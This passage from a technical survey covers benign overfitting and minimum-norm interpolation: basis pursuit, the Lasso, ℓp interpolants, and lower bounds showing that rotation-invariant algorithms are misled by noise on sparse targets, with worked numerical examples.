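A learner that need not fit the training data exactly can do much better than either. The Lasso minimises the squared training error plus a penalty on ‖w‖₁, and with a well-chosen penalty its error is of order σ²s·log(d/s)/n, as Chinot and colleagues note. For one relevant feature, with n = 400 and d = 20,000, that expression is 0.025σ², about a tenth of the error of basis pursuit. If an exact fit is required, the learner can take the Lasso estimate and add the shortest vector that fits its residuals. This vector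 has squared length of about σ²n/d, or 0.02σ² here.

The Lasso's advantage depends on well-behaved noise. Chinot and colleagues show that if the label errors can depend on the inputs in the worst possible way, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than the average squared label error. Basis pursuit achieves that order and has no penalty to tune.

### Norms between ℓ1 and the Euclidean norm

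A compromise is to minimise the ℓp norm, (|w₁|ᵖ + … + |w_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p between 1 and 2. Donhauser and colleagues (2022) worked out the error for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a target with one nonzero weight, a result that Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, summarise. For fixed noise and fixed p, ignoring constants, the error is the larger of

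d^(2p−2)/nᵖ and n/d.

The first term falls as p approaches 1, because the learner then shrinks the relevant weight less. With d = n², it is n^(−0.4) at p = 1.2 and n^(−0.7) at p = 1.1. If p approaches 1 slowly enough as d grows, the error is σ²/n up to logarithmic factors, while ℓ1 itself gives the larger σ²/log n. So ℓ1, the norm that favours sparsity most strongly, is not the best choice for interpolating noisy labels, even when the target has a single nonzero weight.

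Until 2026, most of these results relied on Gaussian inputs. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, prove sharp bounds for p from slightly above 1 up to 2 when the features are independent and symmetric with light tails, such as random signs. Adamczak and colleagues cover every p strictly between 1 and infinity and allow unequal variances, and one version of their theorem needs only mild tail conditions.

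*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* proves that the error can tend to zero for any p above 1 when the target depends on a few strong features and M weak features of equal variance absorb the noise. For p up to 2, one condition is that n be much smaller than M^(2−2/p). The exponent is 1 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) but only 0.18 at p = 1.1, so the required number of weak features grows rapidly as p approaches 1.

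At p = 1 the result can fail completely. In the paper's counterexample, the true weights are all zero, one feature has values 1 and −1, and a huge number of weaker features have values v and −v. If d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, every pattern of signs across the n examples is likely to appear among the weak features. The smallest ℓ1 norm of weights on these features that fit a list of residuals is then the largest absolute residual divided by v. With Gaussian features, that norm would be nearly proportional to the Euclidean norm of the residuals.

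When v is small, basis pursuit therefore sets the strong feature's weight mainly to reduce the largest residual, so a few extreme label errors can determine that weight. For a suitable noise distribution, basis pursuit's error is at least σ²log(n)/9, which grows with n, with probability at least one fifth. The construction needs about 42 million features for only 20 examples. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 400 examples and far fewer features than the construction would need, and random-sign features gave almost the same error as Gaussian ones.

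### With noise, the gap persists beyond d examples

When labels are noise-free, the disadvantage of rotation-invariant algorithms ends at n = d, where least squares recovers w* exactly. With noise it continues. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, study a learner that sees d perpendicular inputs of length √d, in a random orientation, m times each. The label is the first feature plus fresh Gaussian noise. Every rotation-invariant algorithm then has an expected error of at least

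((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

The averaged data vector Xᵀy/(md) equals w* plus independent noise of variance σ²/(md) in each of the d coordinates, or σ²/m in total. A rotation-invariant algorithm has no basis for favoring one coordinate over another, so it can do no better than shrink the whole vector, which leaves an error of about σ²/(σ² + m) at best. A learner designed for sparse targets can set every small coordinate to zero, leaving noise in only one coordinate.

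Warmuth and colleagues prove an upper bound of order σ²log(d)/(md) on the error of an early-stopped version of the exponentiated gradient algorithm, which is multiplicative. With d = 1,024, σ² = 1 and m = 120 (122,880 examples), this upper bound is 0.0012 and holds with probability 99.9 percent, while the bound for rotation-invariant algorithms is 0.0083. In their experiments, multiplicative algorithms did far better than the upper bound.

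Early stopping is necessary because all these algorithms minimise the same loss and end at the same least-squares solution, differing only in the paths they take. In this problem, gradient descent from zero moves straight towards the solution and learns signal and noise at the same rate. Multiplicative updates first pass very close to the sparse target and fit the noise later. Adagrad curves away from the sparse target because its separate step sizes favour the small weights. An algorithm that depends on the axes therefore does not necessarily help with sparse targets.

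The idea was also tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, using networks with two hidden layers. A fully connected network and one with spindly input connections both reached 85 percent accuracy. Doubling the number of inputs by adding pixels of pure noise left the spindly network at 85 percent but lowered the fully connected one to 71 percent. Real images do not have a rotationally symmetric distribution, so the theorem does not predict this result, though the result is consistent with it.

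Noise can enter even when the rule behind the labels is exact. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, consider labels of 1 or −1, where the probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x · w*)). If the learner sees the probabilities themselves, as when one model trains on another's outputs, each one gives a noise-free linear equation for w*, and more than d examples determine it. If the learner sees only the sampled labels, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess risk of at least order

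(d − 1)/n.

The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the true weight vector w* has length 1. Excess risk is the expected logistic loss minus that of w*. Gradient descent on the spindly network achieves excess risk of order s·log(d)/n, where d is the number of features, s is the number of relevant features, and n is the number of examples. With d = 1,000, s = 10 and n = 100,000, s·log(d)/n is about 0.0007, compared with 0.01 for d/n, ignoring constants.

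### When the target is dense

A learner that favours sparse weights does worse than ŵ when the target has no preferred axes. For noise-free labels, isotropic Gaussian inputs and a target in a random direction, the earlier formula gives any linear rule v an average error of (1 − n/d)‖w*‖² plus the average squared distance from v to ŵ. This second term is the extra error from using v instead of ŵ. If v is an interpolant, v − ŵ lies in the null space, so the squared distance is ‖v‖² − ‖ŵ‖².

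When d is much larger than n, the labels from a dense random target look like pure noise of variance ‖w*‖². The basis pursuit solution then has squared length of about ‖w*‖²/log(d/n), and ŵ has about (n/d)‖w*‖². The relative error of basis pursuit is therefore roughly

1 + 1/log(d/n) − 2n/d.

For 400 examples and 20,000 features this is 1.22, so predicting zero would be more accurate. The relative error of ŵ is 0.98, which is only slightly better than predicting zero, but on noise-free labels ŵ is never worse. In that setting, assuming sparsity can remove the error entirely if the target is sparse, but otherwise it raises the error above that of ŵ by about a quarter of the zero predictor's error.

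Many targets fall between the two extremes, with a few large weights and many small ones. The bound by Chinot and colleagues for general targets contains an extra term of order ‖w*‖₁²·log(d/n)/n. Relative to ‖w*‖², this term is proportional to the ratio ‖w*‖₁²/‖w*‖². The ratio equals s for a target with s equal nonzero weights, and can be much smaller than the number of nonzero weights when they are unequal. For example, it is about 34 for the 1,000 nonzero weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1,000. Both interpolants fit the training labels exactly, so a learner who is unsure which case applies can compare their errors on held-out examples.
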